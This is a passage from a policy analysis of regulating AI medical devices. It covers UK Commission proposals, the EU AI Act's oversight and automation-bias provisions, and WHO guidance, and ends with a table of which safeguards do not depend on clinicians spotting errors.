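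The first hospitals to use a device may also be unusual. The MHRA's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026) record a proposal from March to accredit providers that could show they were "AI ready" and give them earlier access. That would put new devices where staff are best prepared for them, but the results might not apply elsewhere. The tool in the earlier example could pass its learner stage in a specialist clinic, where half of its flags were correct, and then give family doctors mostly false alarms, since only one in 12 flags was correct in general practice. The MHRA could reduce this risk by asking for results from both settings before lifting the restrictions.

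A learner stage also has to include enough cases. Five hospitals that each see 20 cases of a disease a year would supply 100 cases in a year. If the device's sensitivity was around 90%, they could measure it to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to detect a serious failure but not a modest decline.

The Commission also wants manufacturers, hospitals and others to share responsibility for managing AI safely. According to HTN, it expects the health departments to develop an "AI readiness toolbox" for particular medical products. Hospitals would use it to judge whether they were ready for a product, put the necessary risk controls in place and set up governance. They would share their methods and controls, and in return could see those of others.

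A shared collection of controls could save hospitals a lot of duplicated work. A small hospital could copy a tested procedure for a sepsis alarm, including who responds to it at night and what staff do when it fails. But a hospital without AI expertise may also be bad at judging its own readiness, and poor controls can spread through the collection as easily as good ones.

Shared responsibility can also leave everyone assuming that someone else is in charge, so contracts need to assign responsibility for each control. For an ambient scribe, the contract might require the supplier to test every new version for omitted doses and give the hospital a week's notice of changes. The hospital might have to train staff and audit 200 notes a month. The doctor would still read each note before signing it, but she would no longer be the only person looking for a fault that affects every note. A supplier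 with many customers may refuse such terms from a single family practice, so national contract terms would help small practices most.

The Commission would back these arrangements with stronger enforcement. MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026) reports that the Commission wants more powers for the MHRA and continuous monitoring of new tools. The Commission also recommends public access to safety information, which could let a doctor see that other hospitals had reported the same fault. But enforcement begins only after someone finds a problem. The MHRA created the Commission that recommends giving it more power, although *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, describes the Commission as independent.

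Members of the public told the Commission that they wanted meaningful human oversight, and that they wanted AI and people each to do what they are good at. These wishes conflict if oversight means watching for rare errors, which people do badly. A doctor may be much better at explaining a result, or at noticing that it doesn't fit the patient.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* says the government and the MHRA will consider the recommendations. Until they act, a clinician's duties remain the same.

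### Automation bias in European law

The EU has gone further and put human oversight into legislation. The AI Act treats a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, which covers most diagnostic software. Under Article 14, the manufacturer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, those people must be able to:

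- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system safely.

The mention of automation bias makes overreliance partly a design problem for the manufacturer. A manufacturer would struggle to defend a thyroid tool that showed "highly suspicious" in red, put its reasons behind three menus and required a written explanation only from doctors who disagreed. A better design might have the endocrinologist enter their own reading first, show which features led to the flag, and make overriding it as easy as accepting it.

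Article 14 requires only that users can remain aware of automation bias. A manufacturer might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. In the second Lahore trial, automation bias persisted after 20 hours of training, so a warning is unlikely to achieve much. The article sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch and doesn't expressly require a test with deliberately wrong outputs. Such a test would provide the most direct evidence that a design works.

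Article 26 covers "deployers", which include hospitals. They must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs it generates for at least six months where they control them, and suspend its use and inform the manufacturer if they have reason to think it poses a risk. A nurse could therefore point to a legal duty if her hospital gave her a sepsis alarm without training or the authority to question it. But the article doesn't specify how much time she must have for oversight, or whether "support" means an extra colleague or just a phone number to call.

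Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, took effect in February 2025. It originally required manufacturers and deployers to do their best to make sure that staff who use AI know enough about it, given their training and the setting. It specified no course, test or number of hours. The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the Omnibus, a law that amends the Act, would have replaced this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Older advice to employers may therefore not match the amended wording. AI literacy helps clinicians understand why a device's flags can be false, but it doesn't enable them to identify which flags are false.

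The main rules for devices, the high-risk duties, do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses, including emergency patient triage.

Manufacturers object that they will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the device regulations, which overlap. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk rules don't apply directly. That would spare manufacturers some duplicate work, but the protection against automation bias would depend on whether the EU wrote it into device law.

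### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) can advise governments but can't regulate devices. Its 2024 guidance covers large multimodal models, which are generative AI models that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. The WHO warns that automation bias may make professionals overlook errors they would otherwise have noticed. It recommends that governments have a regulator assess these models for use in health care. It also recommends independent audits after release for models used on a large scale. The audits would add a check that doesn't rely on the treating clinician, but many countries may lack the staff to carry them out.

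### Which proposals depend on the clinician noticing errors

A useful test is to imagine that the clinician accepts every output and see which safeguards would still work:

| Proposal | Who would find an error | Would it work if clinicians noticed nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA competency testing | Examiners, before sale | Yes, for faults that the tests cover |
| FDA sample review | Independent reviewers | Yes, for errors visible in the record |
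| Developer accountability | The developer, or a patient who makes a claim | Partly, because someone must still discover the harm |
| UK staged authorisation | Supervisors at the first sites | Only if they check separately from the treating clinicians |
| UK readiness toolbox | Depends on the controls a hospital chooses | Only if these include local testing or audits |
| EU Article 4, AI literacy | The clinician | No |
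| EU Article 14, oversight by design | The clinician, with help from the design | No |
| EU Article 26, deployers' duties | The clinician and the hospital | Partly, through the hospital's monitoring |
| WHO audits | Independent auditors | Yes, for patterns across many patients |

The table leaves out the FDA's risk axes because they determine how much testing a device needs and don't find errors. They still depend on clinicians indirectly, since a function ranks lower on the risk scale when a clinician supervises it.

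The safeguards that would remain are better at finding a faulty device than at protecting a particular patient. In the earlier example, hospitals used a device 50,000 times a month and 4% of its outputs, or 2,000, were wrong. Reviewers who sampled 1,000 outputs would see about 40 of those errors, enough to show a problem. The treating clinician would still be the only person who could catch any of the other 1,960 in time.
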